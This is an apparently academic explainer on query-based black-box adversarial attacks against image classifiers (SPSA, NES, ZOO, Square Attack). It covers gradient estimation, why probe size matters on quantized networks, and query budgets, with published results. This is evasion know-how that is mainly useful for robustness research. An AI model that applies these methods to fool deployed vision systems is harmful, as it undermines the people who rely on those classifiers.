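When n is much smaller than D, the cosine is close to √(n/D), so doubling it takes four times as many queries. *QEBA* (2020), which studies attacks with label-only access, derives an upper bound on the expected cosine that contains the same square root, multiplied by a constant between 0.64 and 1. For 128 mutually perpendicular directions and 3,072 inputs, the bound is between 0.13 and 0.20.

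With 3,072 directions, SPSA uses 6,144 queries, as many as measuring each input coordinate separately. On a linear function, the separate measurements would give the exact gradient, while the SPSA estimate is still 45 degrees away from it. SPSA is therefore a poor way to obtain a complete gradient, but it lets the attacker start changing the image after a few queries.

### Why a poor estimate can still make progress

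Every estimate contains the true gradient plus random noise. Over many steps, the gradient part adds up because its direction stays the same, while the noise partly cancels. On a linear function, the total displacement after T steps with n fresh directions each has the same typical cosine with the true gradient as one step with nT directions. The total displacement after 64 steps with 128 directions each is therefore as well aligned with the gradient as one step with 8,192 directions, although each of the 64 steps has a cosine of only 0.2.

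Adam's running average has a similar effect within the attack. It usually gives the newest estimate a weight of one tenth, so its noise variance eventually falls to a nineteenth of a single estimate's. If the slopes stay the same, this raises the cosine at n = 128 from 0.20 to about 0.66.

Attacks with an L∞ limit can also work when many of the estimated signs are wrong. Suppose all 3,072 slopes are equally steep. With n = 128, the noise in each entry is about 4.9 times the slope itself, so the estimate has the right sign for about 58 per cent of the inputs. If the attacker moves every input by one level according to these signs, 58 per cent of the moves are right and 42 per cent are wrong, so f changes by about 16 per cent as much as it would with perfect signs. In the next step, the errors fall on different inputs.

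Attacks on large images can succeed with even worse estimates. Uesato and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, an ImageNet network with 75 per cent accuracy, at ε = 2 levels out of 255 with up to 300 steps. SPSA with 256 directions per step reduced accuracy to 29 per cent, although the formula gives a cosine of only 0.04 for ResNet-50's usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. With 8,192 directions, the cosine would be about 0.23, and accuracy fell to zero.

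Spall observed the same averaging when training a neural network with 412 weights to control a wastewater plant. SPSA and one-at-a-time differences reached similar accuracy after 80 steps, but SPSA used 160 measurements and the other method used 65,920. Spall's theory predicts this saving for long runs with well-chosen, shrinking steps, and he notes that SPSA compares best when the measurements are noisy. A network usually returns the same output for the same image, so an attacker may save fewer queries.

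The argument also depends on the gradient changing slowly. On a strongly curved function, the gradient may change direction before the noise cancels, and an attacker who takes smaller steps to compensate needs more of them. In *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a standard convergence bound that still gets worse as D grows. But they found that 50 directions per step were enough to train language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights along nearly the same path as ordinary gradient descent. They explain that a step built from random directions can change the model's outputs much as a gradient step would, even when it is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

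### NES and the blurred function

NES draws each entry of the direction u from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the version that Ilyas and colleagues use, the estimate from n directions is

ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) Σ (f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)) uᵢ

where σ is the probe size. The formula multiplies by u where SPSA divides by v, which avoids the huge reciprocals of small Gaussian entries. The attack then takes PGD steps using only the sign of the estimate.

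Gaussian directions vary in length, which adds a little noise. Li and colleagues calculate the average squared length of a single estimate as (D + 2)‖g‖² for Gaussian directions and D‖g‖² for ±1 directions. The relative squared error is therefore (D + 1)/n with Gaussian directions, compared with (D − 1)/n with ±1 directions. For a CIFAR-10 image and 128 directions, both round to 24.0.

Hayes (2018), in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*, compared NES and SPSA on 1,000 ImageNet-like images at ε = 0.05, targeting the class the network considered least likely for each image. Two-sided NES, two-sided SPSA and a version with uniform entries all succeeded on every image, with similar query counts, at probe sizes from 0.0001 to 0.01. One-sided SPSA succeeded on 99.9 per cent of images with a probe size of 0.0001 but on only 10 per cent with 0.01, presumably because curvature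 does not cancel when only one side is probed. On these networks, probing both sides mattered much more than the choice of random directions.

Ilyas and colleagues had already shown that an NES attack can succeed even when each gradient estimate is inaccurate. Their attack made Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong class to 99.2 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet images, also at ε = 0.05. Each step used 50 noisy copies of the image, in pairs with opposite noise, and σ = 0.001. With 268,203 inputs, the cosine similarity between such an estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.01.

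NES also has an exact interpretation. Let f_σ be a blurred copy of f, whose value at x is the average of f over Gaussian noise around x:

f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + σu) ]

The gradient of this copy is

∇f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + σu) · u ] / σ

The formula holds because f_σ(x) is a weighted average of f over all points z, with weights that form a bell curve centred on x. Moving x changes the weights but not the values f(z). The weight at z grows at a relative rate of (z − x)/σ² = u/σ, and averaging f(z) times this rate gives the formula. Pairing each u with −u leaves the average unchanged and produces the two-point estimate. The average NES estimate therefore equals the gradient of the blurred function at any probe size. The formula uses only values of f, so it also applies where f has no slope, as in a network with rounded activations.

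Blurring can help even when f is smooth. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) rises steadily apart from a small ripple, but its exact slope swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at nearly half of all points. Blurring with σ = 0.01 removes practically all of the ripple and leaves a slope of 1 everywhere. With σ = 0.0001, more than 99 per cent of the ripple remains, and the estimate is about as misleading as the exact slope.

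SPSA smooths the function slightly differently. For a fixed x, its expected estimate for input i is the two-point difference in that input, averaged over random shifts of ±δ in all the other inputs.

### ZOO: the Carlini-Wagner attack without backpropagation

Chen and colleagues wanted to run the Carlini-Wagner attack with score access. The original needs the logits and the exact gradient, so they replaced the logits with logarithms of the class probabilities F and the gradient with finite differences. Their attack minimises

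‖x − x₀‖₂² + c · f(x), with f(x) = max( log F_y(x) − max_{i≠y} log F_i(x), −κ )

where x₀ is the original image and c again sets the weight on misclassification. The constant κ, which they normally set to zero, can demand a clear lead for the wrong class. The difference of logarithms is the margin again. They found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. To force a particular wrong class t, the attacker replaces f with the largest other log-probability minus that of t.

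Each step of the attack updates a few inputs and leaves the rest alone:

1. Pick a batch of 128 inputs at random.
2. For each chosen input i, query the network at x + heᵢ and x − heᵢ, where eᵢ is 1 for input i and 0 elsewhere, and compute the slope ĝᵢ = (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / (2h).
3. Update each chosen input, using either Adam or Newton's method.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

This is coordinate descent. Chen and colleagues used h = 0.0001 in all their experiments, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. One level of an 8-bit image is 0.0039 on that scale, about 39 times h, so the attack works only if the network accepts images that aren't rounded to whole levels.

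The Adam version keeps separate running averages and a step counter for every input. Newton's method also needs the curvature, which one additional query at x supplies for the whole batch:

ĥᵢ = (f(x + heᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − heᵢ)) / h²

If the curvature is positive, the input moves by −α · ĝᵢ/ĥᵢ, and otherwise by −α · ĝᵢ. Adam usually gave smaller distortions and took less time than this update. One reason may be numerical precision. If f is about 10, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about a millionth apart. A rounding error of that size changes the slope by about 0.005 when divided by 2h = 0.0002, but changes the curvature by about 100 when divided by h² = 0.00000001.

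Changing one input at a time can be as informative as changing them all. Ma and Huang include choosing a random coordinate, suitably scaled, among the methods with the smallest possible squared error. But each ZOO step changes only the inputs in its batch, which is a handicap under an L∞ limit, where strong attacks usually change nearly every pixel a little. In the ResNet-50 test with 256 estimates per step, the model's accuracy was 72 per cent under ZOO, 29 per cent under SPSA and 30 per cent under NES. At that batch size, ZOO can change at most 76,800 of the 150,528 inputs in 300 steps. With 8,192 estimates per step, ZOO could update every input many times, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent. The test used a basic version of ZOO, without the additions that Chen and colleagues had made for large images.

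### ZOO's three savings and its original results

To attack Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues optimised a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged it to 299 by 299 and added it to the photograph. This cut the number of variables to optimise from 268,203 to 3,072. The drawback is that enlarged noise is smooth, and smooth noise may not be able to turn a difficult image into an adversarial example.

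A hierarchical attack deals with this by starting with the small noise image and enlarging it when progress slows, which adds variables while keeping the noise found so far. The attack then uses importance sampling to choose which variables to update most often. It divides the picture into 8 by 8 regions and favours those where the pixel values have already changed most, which tend to lie near the main object.

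The ZOO paper tests dimension reduction, the hierarchical scheme and importance sampling together on a photograph of a bagel that its basic attack had failed to get misclassified. Inception-v3 initially gave "bagel" a probability of 97 per cent and the target label, "grand piano", 0.0006 per cent. The noise image grew from 32 to 64 pixels a side after 2,000 steps and to 128 after 10,000. The attack first succeeded at step 15,227, and its final L2 distortion was 3.4, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 1.7 levels out of 255 per colour value. Without importance sampling it needed 17,403 steps, and without the hierarchical scheme it did not succeed within the 20,000 steps allowed. These results come from one photograph, so they don't establish how much each technique helps in general.

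The broader results, from 2017, compare ZOO using Adam with the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which had full access to the network. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A targeted attack must make the network predict a particular wrong class.

| data and goal | ZOO success | ZOO mean L2 | Carlini-Wagner success | Carlini-Wagner mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong class | 100% | 1.50 | 100% | 1.48 |
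| MNIST, targeted | 98.9% | 1.99 | 100% | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 100% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 96.8% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 88.9% | 1.20 | 100% | 0.37 |

On the two small datasets, ZOO nearly matched an attacker with full access to the model in both success rate and distortion. On ImageNet, it succeeded less often than that attacker and needed about three times the distortion. Chen and colleagues stopped each ImageNet attack after 1,500 steps and used only the smallest noise image. They also fixed c at 10, because searching for the best value would have taken too much computation.

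At the time, the main alternative to ZOO was to train a surrogate and transfer adversarial examples from it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner examples from a surrogate fooled the target in 25 per cent of untargeted attacks and 5 per cent of targeted ones, with much larger distortions than ZOO's. Using FGSM on the surrogate raised the untargeted rate to 76 per cent, but the perturbations were very visible, with an ε of 0.4.

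Later attacks kept parts of ZOO but stopped measuring one coordinate at a time. *AutoZOOM* (2018) uses a single random direction per step until it finds an adversarial example, then averages several directions to reduce the distortion. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) biases the random directions towards the gradient of a surrogate network, which saves queries when the surrogate and the target have similar gradients.

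## Probe size and rounding step: why SPSA can work where ZOO fails

SPSA and ZOO both avoid backpropagation, but they can give opposite results on the same quantized network. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2-bit weights and activations, Bernhard and colleagues found that ZOO left 83 per cent of images correctly classified and SPSA left none. Both attacks estimate a slope, and because quantization makes the network's output change in steps, the estimate depends on the probe size. ZOO normally changes one pixel value by 0.0001, while SPSA changes all of them by 0.01.

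### A finite difference on a staircase

The two-bit rounding function Q has a rounding step of 1/3. Apart from its jumps it is flat, but over a longer distance it rises as fast as its input, so its overall slope is 1. A two-point difference with probe size p gives

(Q(a + p) − Q(a − p)) / (2p)

As long as 2p is smaller than the rounding step, this has only two possible values. It is zero if no rounding threshold lies between the two points, and (1/3)/(2p) if one does. Away from the ends of the range, this gives:

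| probe size p | positions with a non-zero estimate | estimate at those positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.06% | 1,667 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 16.7 |
| 0.167 (half a step) | 100% | 1 |

The estimate is right on average over all positions, because the share of positions where it is nonzero, multiplied by its size there relative to the true slope, is always 1. But an attacker works from one image, where each activation has one value. With p = 0.0001, the estimate is zero at 9,994 positions out of 10,000 and over 1,600 times too steep at the other six. A smaller probe reduces the error on a smooth function, apart from numerical noise, but on a staircase it makes the nonzero estimates rarer and larger.

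The earlier cat-and-dog network averages two pixel values and rounds the result to two bits. At the input (0.48, 0.50), the average is 0.49, just below the rounding threshold at 0.5. ZOO's probe shifts the average by only 0.00005, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero for both pixels. When SPSA with δ = 0.02 moves both pixels together, the average goes from 0.47 to 0.51, the score changes by 1/3, and the estimate is 8.3 for each pixel. When it moves them in opposite directions, the average stays at 0.49 and the estimate is zero. The mean over all four directions is 4.2 for each pixel. This is about eight times the slope of the unrounded network, but it has the right sign, which is enough for an attacker to choose which way to change each pixel.

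### How random shifts straighten the steps

Random probes can recover the overall slope even where the function is flat. If we measure distances in rounding steps, rounding goes to the nearest whole number, so z = 0.3 rounds to 0. If we add noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 before rounding, the sum lies between −0.2 and 0.8. It exceeds 0.5 and rounds to 1 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise rounds to 0, so the average result is 0.3. The average equals z for any other value of z too, so the averaged staircase is a straight line with slope 1. Audio engineers use this effect, called dithering, to preserve sounds quieter than one rounding step.

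Gaussian noise works almost as well if it is wide enough. Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ turns each jump into a smooth rise, and the slope at z is a sum of bell curves centred on the thresholds:

slope(z) = Σₖ exp(−(z − k − ½)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)), summed over all whole numbers k

| σ, in rounding steps | slope in the middle of a flat stretch | slope at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
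| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 3.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.986 | 1.014 |

At σ = 0.5 the slope stays within 2 per cent of 1 everywhere. At σ = 0.1 the averaged function is still a staircase with slightly rounded edges, and its slope is almost zero in the middle of each flat stretch. An attacker starting there could average thousands of queries and learn nothing, because hardly any would cross a threshold.

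Much of the theory of gradient-free optimisation doesn't cover staircase functions. The convergence results that Chen and colleagues cite for methods like ZOO assume a smooth function, for which the estimation error vanishes as h goes to zero. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Nonsmooth Composite Optimization* (2025) allows kinks, but requires the output to change by at most G times the distance moved, for some fixed G. Blurring the function over a radius δ then changes its value by at most δG, and the slope of the blurred function changes at a rate of at most a constant times G√d/δ, where d is the number of inputs. A wider probe therefore gives a steadier slope but describes the original function less accurately. A staircase has no finite G, because its output jumps over an arbitrarily short distance. *A Parameter-Free and Near-Optimal Zeroth-Order Algorithm for Stochastic Convex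 Optimization* (2025) likewise gives its gradient formula for continuous functions.

Gupal and Norkin handled discontinuous functions in 1977 by averaging them twice over uniform noise. The first average turns a jump into a ramp with two sharp corners, and the second smooths the corners. *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes* (2025) uses Gaussian noise instead and extends convergence results to functions that may have jumps, with step sizes that shrink over time. It also proves that, as the blur shrinks, the blurred functions approach the original in a sense that links their minima to the original's. These results support starting with a wide probe and narrowing it gradually, but they concern the long run and don't show which probe size works best within a few hundred steps.

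SPSA fits this theory only approximately because its directions have entries of ±1 rather than Gaussian entries. *A Dimension-Insensitive Algorithm for Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2021) defines the corresponding average over all 2^d combinations of signs. For a staircase function, this average still has jumps, but they are smaller and there are many more of them. With many inputs, the difference from Gaussian blurring should be slight.

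### The two probes at a single neuron

What counts for a rounded activation is how far the probe shifts the weighted sum before rounding. Consider a neuron with m inputs whose weights all have the same size |w|. ZOO changes one input by h, so it shifts the sum by h|w|. SPSA changes every input by δ in a random direction. The m contributions partly cancel, and the typical shift is δ|w|√m. For a large m, the shifts follow a bell curve with this standard deviation. The ratio between the two attacks is

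δ|w|√m / (h|w|) = (δ/h) · √m

Bernhard and colleagues ran the original ZOO code and list no value for h, so they presumably used the usual 0.0001. For SPSA, they set δ = 0.01. A first-layer neuron in their networks receives a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour values each, so m = 27 and the ratio is 100 × √27, or about 520. If the first rounding comes one layer later, the activation depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, or 75 values, and the ratio is about 870, assuming all the values matter equally.

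Most of this advantage comes from SPSA's larger probe size, which contributes a factor of 100. Moving all the pixels together contributes a factor of 5.2. With h = 0.01, ZOO would still move one pixel value at a time, but its shift at a first-layer neuron would be only about five times smaller than SPSA's.

### Many neurons, each near or far from a threshold

Even with a ratio of 520, SPSA does not smooth out every neuron. If the weights have size 0.2, SPSA's typical shift is 0.01 × 0.2 × 5.2, or about 0.010, which is only 0.03 of a two-bit rounding step. The Gaussian calculation shows that a single neuron in the middle of a flat stretch would hardly ever respond to such a small shift.

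The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 128 filters, each applied at 32 by 32 positions, which gives 131,072 activations. Some of these are always close to a threshold. If their values are spread evenly between thresholds, the expected number of crossings between an attack's two queries follows from the size of the shift:

- ZOO's pixel value feeds 1,152 of these activations, and the weighted sums differ by 0.00004 between the two queries. The expected number of crossings is 0.14, so about 87 per cent of the pairs cause no crossing at all and yield a slope of exactly zero.
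- SPSA's pair affects all 131,072 activations, whose sums differ by about 0.017 on average. About 6,500 of them cross a threshold.

These figures are illustrative, since real weights vary and many activations lie outside the range where rounding has thresholds. But they show how SPSA can measure a slope even though its shift is a small fraction of a rounding step. The neurons' activations lie at different points between thresholds, and this variation has the same effect as the random noise in the dithering example. Rounding exaggerates the change in each activation that crosses a threshold and removes the change in the others, but over thousands of neurons these errors partly cancel.

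ZOO produces too few crossings for this. When one activation crosses, the estimate exaggerates its contribution by a factor of more than 8,000 and leaves out the other 1,151 activations. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because a network without internal randomness returns the same two outputs. SPSA draws a new direction each time, so a different set of activations crosses.

An occasional spike can also disrupt ZOO's later steps. Because Adam scales each step relative to recent slope estimates, the first non-zero estimate produces a full-sized step whether that estimate is 1 or 1,667. After a spike of 1,667, the next two updates move the pixel a further 67 and 52 per cent of a full step in the same direction, even if the new estimates are practically zero.

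Finer rounding helps ZOO. With 8-bit activations between 0 and 1 in the same first layer, the expected number of crossings per ZOO pair rises from 0.14 to about 12. At 8 bits, rounding the image may be a bigger obstacle than rounding the activations.

### When the pixels are rounded too

Some systems accept only whole pixel levels, so they round the input with a step about 40 times ZOO's h. A stored image starts exactly on whole levels, midway between rounding thresholds, so both of ZOO's queries round back to the original image. Every estimated slope is therefore zero, whatever the network computes, and the attack never changes the image.

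SPSA's probe size, δ, is about 2.5 rounding steps. A pixel at level 120 moves to 122.55 and 117.45, which round to 123 and 117. The pixel therefore changes by three levels each way instead of 2.55, which makes the gradient estimate about 18 per cent too large. This factor is the same for every pixel except those close to black or white, so the direction of the estimate hardly changes. ZOO could avoid the rounding problem by probing one whole level at a time.

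This may explain why Costa and Pinto's ZOO attack on an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network did not change a single pixel on average. They don't list the attack's probe size, so the cause remains uncertain.

Using a wide input probe does not remove the rounding of output scores. If a device reports probabilities to two decimal places and the correct class has a probability of 0.9999, the reported score stays at 1.00 after a small drop in confidence. Any attack that estimates slopes from these scores will therefore get a slope of zero until a probe lowers the probability enough to change the reported score.

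### Probes that are too wide, and several rounded layers

Increasing the probe size eventually hides the details that an attacker needs. The earlier example with one input x and two rounded neurons has the score

s = Q(x, 2) − 2·Q(x − 0.16, 2) + 1/6

and the class changes when the score becomes positive. Starting from x = 0.49 with a limit of 0.03, the attacker must raise x to succeed. A two-point difference gives three different answers depending on the probe size:

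| probe size | score at x − p | score at x + p | estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| 0.03 | −1/6 | +1/6 | +5.6 |
| 0.2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | −2.5 |

The smallest probe gives a slope of zero, and the largest gives a slope with the wrong sign. This negative slope describes the function fairly well between 0.29 and 0.69, but the attacker can only reach values between 0.46 and 0.52. A useful probe must therefore be wide enough to cross thresholds but narrow enough that its slope describes the function within the perturbation limit.

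Averaging over a very wide range also reproduces the error of the straight-through estimator. Uniform noise one rounding step wide turns both neurons into straight lines, and the average slope becomes −1, the same as the estimator's. SPSA does better than the estimator at intermediate widths, where SPSA's result still reflects which thresholds are close to the image.

One-bit activations are harder to smooth because they have a single threshold, so no amount of noise can make their averaged output a straight line. With Gaussian noise, the averaged output is an S-shaped curve, and three standard deviations from the threshold its slope is only about 1 per cent of its maximum. This may partly explain why SPSA was less effective against the fully binarized networks of Bernhard and colleagues than against their 2-bit ones.

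Later rounded layers can also erase a change that gets through the first. Suppose a second-layer neuron averages nine two-bit activations, and the average is 1/3, in the middle of a flat stretch. One crossing in the first layer moves this average by 1/27, but the nearest thresholds are 1/6 away. At least five of the nine activations must cross in the same direction before the neuron's output changes, and then it jumps by 1/3. Each layer can therefore suppress small changes and magnify larger ones. In a wide layer, some neurons will be close enough to a threshold to pass on part of the change, but the single-layer calculation no longer predicts how accurate the final slope will be.

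### What the experiments support

Bernhard and colleagues attribute ZOO's failures to estimated slopes that are either zero or far too large. They argue that the Carlini-Wagner attack avoids both problems because it takes its gradients from a straight-through estimator. Their results with weight-only quantization fit this explanation, since ZOO succeeded on every image when the activations weren't rounded.

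They hypothesize that SPSA gets past the flat stretches and sharp changes because its gradient estimator suits noisy functions. Probe size makes this explanation more specific. A deterministic network has no noise in the usual sense, and an SPSA attack with a tiny δ would run into the same flat stretches as ZOO.

The results across bit widths only partly support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, ZOO did somewhat better as the rounding became finer from two bits to four, as one would expect. But it did best against the one-bit network, where the rounding is coarsest. The one-bit network used a different training method and rounding rule, so its activations may have been closer to their thresholds, but the paper doesn't report how they were distributed.

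Successful ZOO attacks on the fully quantized networks also needed little distortion. Against the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network, their average L2 distortion was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for Carlini-Wagner. Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to ZOO's more accurate gradients at points where the function is neither flat nor sharply curved. But the averages include only successful attacks, so much of the difference may arise because ZOO succeeded mainly on images that were already close to the boundary.

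SPSA can also beat ZOO without rounding, as in the ResNet-50 test, where ZOO updated only some of the pixels. Rounding may therefore not explain every difference between them. The evidence that rounding makes ZOO fail is stronger on CIFAR-10. Uesato and colleagues reduced an ordinary network to zero accuracy with both attacks, and Bernhard and colleagues did the same, using the ZOO settings that later failed on rounded activations. So a shortage of queries or pixel updates alone can't explain the failure.

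Two other experiments by Uesato and colleagues show when a wide probe is useful. In the first, a defence JPEG-compressed each image before classifying it. JPEG compression includes rounding, and the defence had no exact gradient. SPSA with δ = 0.01 attacked the whole system and reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to zero at ε = 2 levels out of 255. The second experiment used a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, with no added rounding. This network's exact gradient was already informative, and finite probes gave almost no advantage. SPSA left 51 per cent accuracy and PGD 47 per cent, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2 per cent of images.

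The most direct test would vary only the probe size. On ordinary networks, Hayes found that two-sided SPSA worked equally well with probes from 0.0001 to 0.01. If the staircase explanation is right, SPSA should become much weaker on a fully quantized network at the lower end of that range, and ZOO should improve with a larger h. Bernhard and colleagues kept δ at 0.01 throughout, so they did not test this prediction.

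### Counting zeros in estimated gradients

Costa and Pinto looked for vanishing slopes directly. They estimated input gradients by finite differences for three versions of a CIFAR-10 network and counted how many entries were zero:

| version of the network | average share of zeros |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 70.20% |
| 16-bit integers | 72.68% |
| 8-bit integers | 88.18% |

The share of non-zero entries fell from about 30 per cent in the floating-point network to 12 per cent in the 8-bit one, as expected if rounding erases small probes. The small difference at 16 bits is also consistent with this explanation, because a 16-bit rounding step is about 1/256 the size of an 8-bit one over the same range.

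Coarse rounding cannot explain the figure of 70 per cent for the floating-point network, because that network has none. One possible cause is the limited precision of 32-bit numbers. *Small errors in random zeroth-order optimization are imaginary* (2021) warns that most gradient-free methods are numerically unstable with very small probes, because they subtract two nearly equal values. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit is 10 higher than the other, which gives the correct class a probability of about 0.99995. If the gap between the logits changes by 0.0002 between the two queries, the probability changes by about 9 billionths. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 60 billionths apart, so the two computed probabilities will usually be identical.

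If Costa and Pinto measured slopes of the probabilities, or of a loss computed from them, many of those slopes could be zero even without quantization. An objective that stops at zero once the image is misclassified, like ZOO's, would add more zeros. Rounding the test images to 8 bits before each query could also produce them. Their description gives neither the probe size nor the output they used, so we cannot tell these causes apart.

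The count also does not detect exploding slopes, because it does not distinguish an estimate of 1 from one of 1,667. Repeating the count with several probe sizes would help show what causes the zeros. Zeros caused by rounding inside the network should become rarer as the probe grows, and zeros caused by rounded pixels should mostly disappear once each probe moves a pixel by at least one level.

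## Query budgets, and attacks that need only comparisons or labels

SPSA gets past small flat stretches by combining many random directions, and each direction requires two queries. The number of queries determines whether an attack is practical against a device or an online service. An evaluator also learns less from a failed attack with a small budget, because the queries may run out before the attack has searched widely. Some later attacks use only whether one score is lower than another, or which class the network predicts, instead of estimating slopes from scores.

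### Counting the queries

For one image, an SPSA or NES attack that runs to its last step uses

queries = steps × directions per step × 2

The two queries of a pair evaluate the network on either side of the current image, but not at the image itself. An attacker who wants to stop at the first success therefore needs one more query per step to check the current image. This is usually worthwhile. Uesato and colleagues let their attacks stop early, and many finished in fewer than ten of the 100 steps allowed.

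Papers often give a "batch size" instead of the number of directions, and the term has two meanings. In the algorithm that Uesato and colleagues published and in the attack library Torchattacks, it is the number of directions. In CleverHans, another attack library, it is the number of inputs that the network evaluates per step, which is twice the number of directions, according to the documentation of its *attacks module*. Bernhard and colleagues ran SPSA with CleverHans, so their batch size of 128 means 64 directions.

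| setting | directions per step | queries per step | queries in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, batch size 8,192 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 1,638,400 |
| Bernhard and colleagues, batch size 128 | 64 | 128 | 12,800 |
| Torchattacks, 128 samples | 128 | 256 | 25,600 |

The figures in the first row are slightly uncertain. Uesato's team released its code through CleverHans, and a GitHub issue, *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly*, attributes the SPSA code there to a user called juesato. If the paper's 8,192 follows the library's convention, it means 4,096 directions and 819,200 queries. But the paper's appendix describes batch size as the number of finite-difference estimates, which supports the larger figure. The budget was 64 or 128 times that of Bernhard and colleagues, depending on which reading is correct.

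The same GitHub discussion reports that the library's gradient estimates were 100 times too small at δ = 0.01. This should have made little difference to the attack, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of those estimates.

The SPSA attack in Torchattacks takes a single step of size 0.01 by default, so no pixel value can move by more than 0.01, even if the perturbation limit is 0.3. An evaluator who keeps these defaults may see the attack fail because it is so short and wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

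One full coordinate-by-coordinate gradient for a 299 by 299 pixel image takes 536,406 queries, so the 1,638,400 queries in the table are enough for only three such gradients. For a CIFAR-10 image, the 12,800 queries of Bernhard and colleagues are enough for two.

With 64 directions, a single SPSA estimate on CIFAR-10 typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the true gradient. But 100 steps use 6,400 directions, and if the gradient stayed the same throughout, the combined movement would have a cosine similarity of about 0.82. This helps explain how such a small budget could reduce the 2-bit network's accuracy to zero. The one-bit network kept 16 per cent accuracy, but a larger attack might have reduced it further.

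ZOO's failure on the same networks is harder to explain by a small query budget. Bernhard and colleagues ran it for 100 steps with ten search steps for the constant c. If they kept the original batch of 128 coordinates, ZOO could use up to 256,000 queries per image, 20 times as many as SPSA. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps almost never lowered the adversarial accuracy in their tests, since extra queries don't help much when most of the estimated slopes are zero.

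### What SPSA, NES and ZOO achieve with the same number of estimates

In the ResNet-50 test at ε = 2/255, Uesato and colleagues used 100 ImageNet pictures and varied the number of estimates per step. The last three columns give the accuracy that remained after up to 300 steps:

| estimates per step | maximum queries | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 153,600 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 307,200 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
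| 2,048 | 1,228,800 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 4,915,200 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With 100 pictures, one percentage point is one picture, so SPSA and NES did equally well. ZOO ran without the query-saving techniques it uses on ImageNet. At full resolution, 512 estimates per step allow about one update per input value over the whole attack, and 2,048 allow about four. The ZOO column therefore shows how well the attack works when it probes a large image one value at a time, and the complete attack might have done better.

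The rows differ in both total budget and batch size, so they don't show how best to divide a fixed number of queries. In a comparison with equal totals, attacks with small batches found their first adversarial examples sooner, but those with large batches were more reliable in the end. Most attacks succeeded long before they reached their maximum budget.

Attacking small images takes far fewer queries. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94.5 per cent accuracy, SPSA cut accuracy to below 5 per cent with 2,048 queries, a third of the number needed to estimate one gradient coordinate by coordinate. All three attacks cut accuracy to zero within 32,768 queries.

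In Hayes's targeted attacks, two-sided SPSA needed a median of 14,586 queries at a probe size of 0.01 and 19,916 at 0.0001. NES needed 14,815 and 20,222 at the same probe sizes. The wider probe needed somewhat fewer queries with both methods, even without rounding.

One-sided SPSA needed the fewest queries, with a median of 10,244 at a probe size of 0.0001. It compares every probe with the same unprobed image, so each direction takes about one query instead of two. An attacker may not get this saving on a quantized network, because the one-sided version needs tiny probes, which rounding is most likely to erase.

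### Square Attack: keep a change if the score improves

Square Attack uses random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s that tries a random change and keeps it if the result is better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, adapted it to images. The attack needs scores, because it tracks the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. But it uses only the order of two margins and never divides their difference by a probe size. The version for an L∞ limit works as follows:

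1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. Its side length follows a fixed schedule that starts with large squares and moves to small ones.
3. Pick a random sign for each colour channel and set the shift to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
4. Query the network once. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise restore the old values.
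5. Stop when the network misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

The first squares cover about 5 per cent of the image, so they are 7 pixels wide on a CIFAR-10 image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the schedule halves the area eight times, the last at step 8,000. By then, each square on a CIFAR-10 image is a single pixel.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The counts include only successful attacks on pictures that the network had first classified correctly:

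| network | failed attacks | mean queries | median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of one means that the opening stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the pictures. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for SPSA, because the limit of 0.05 is more than six times the 2/255 in the ResNet-50 comparison, and Hayes required the attack to produce a particular wrong class. A fairer comparison is with Bandits, a finite-difference attack designed to save queries, which needed a mean of 727 queries on ResNet-50 in the same experiment.

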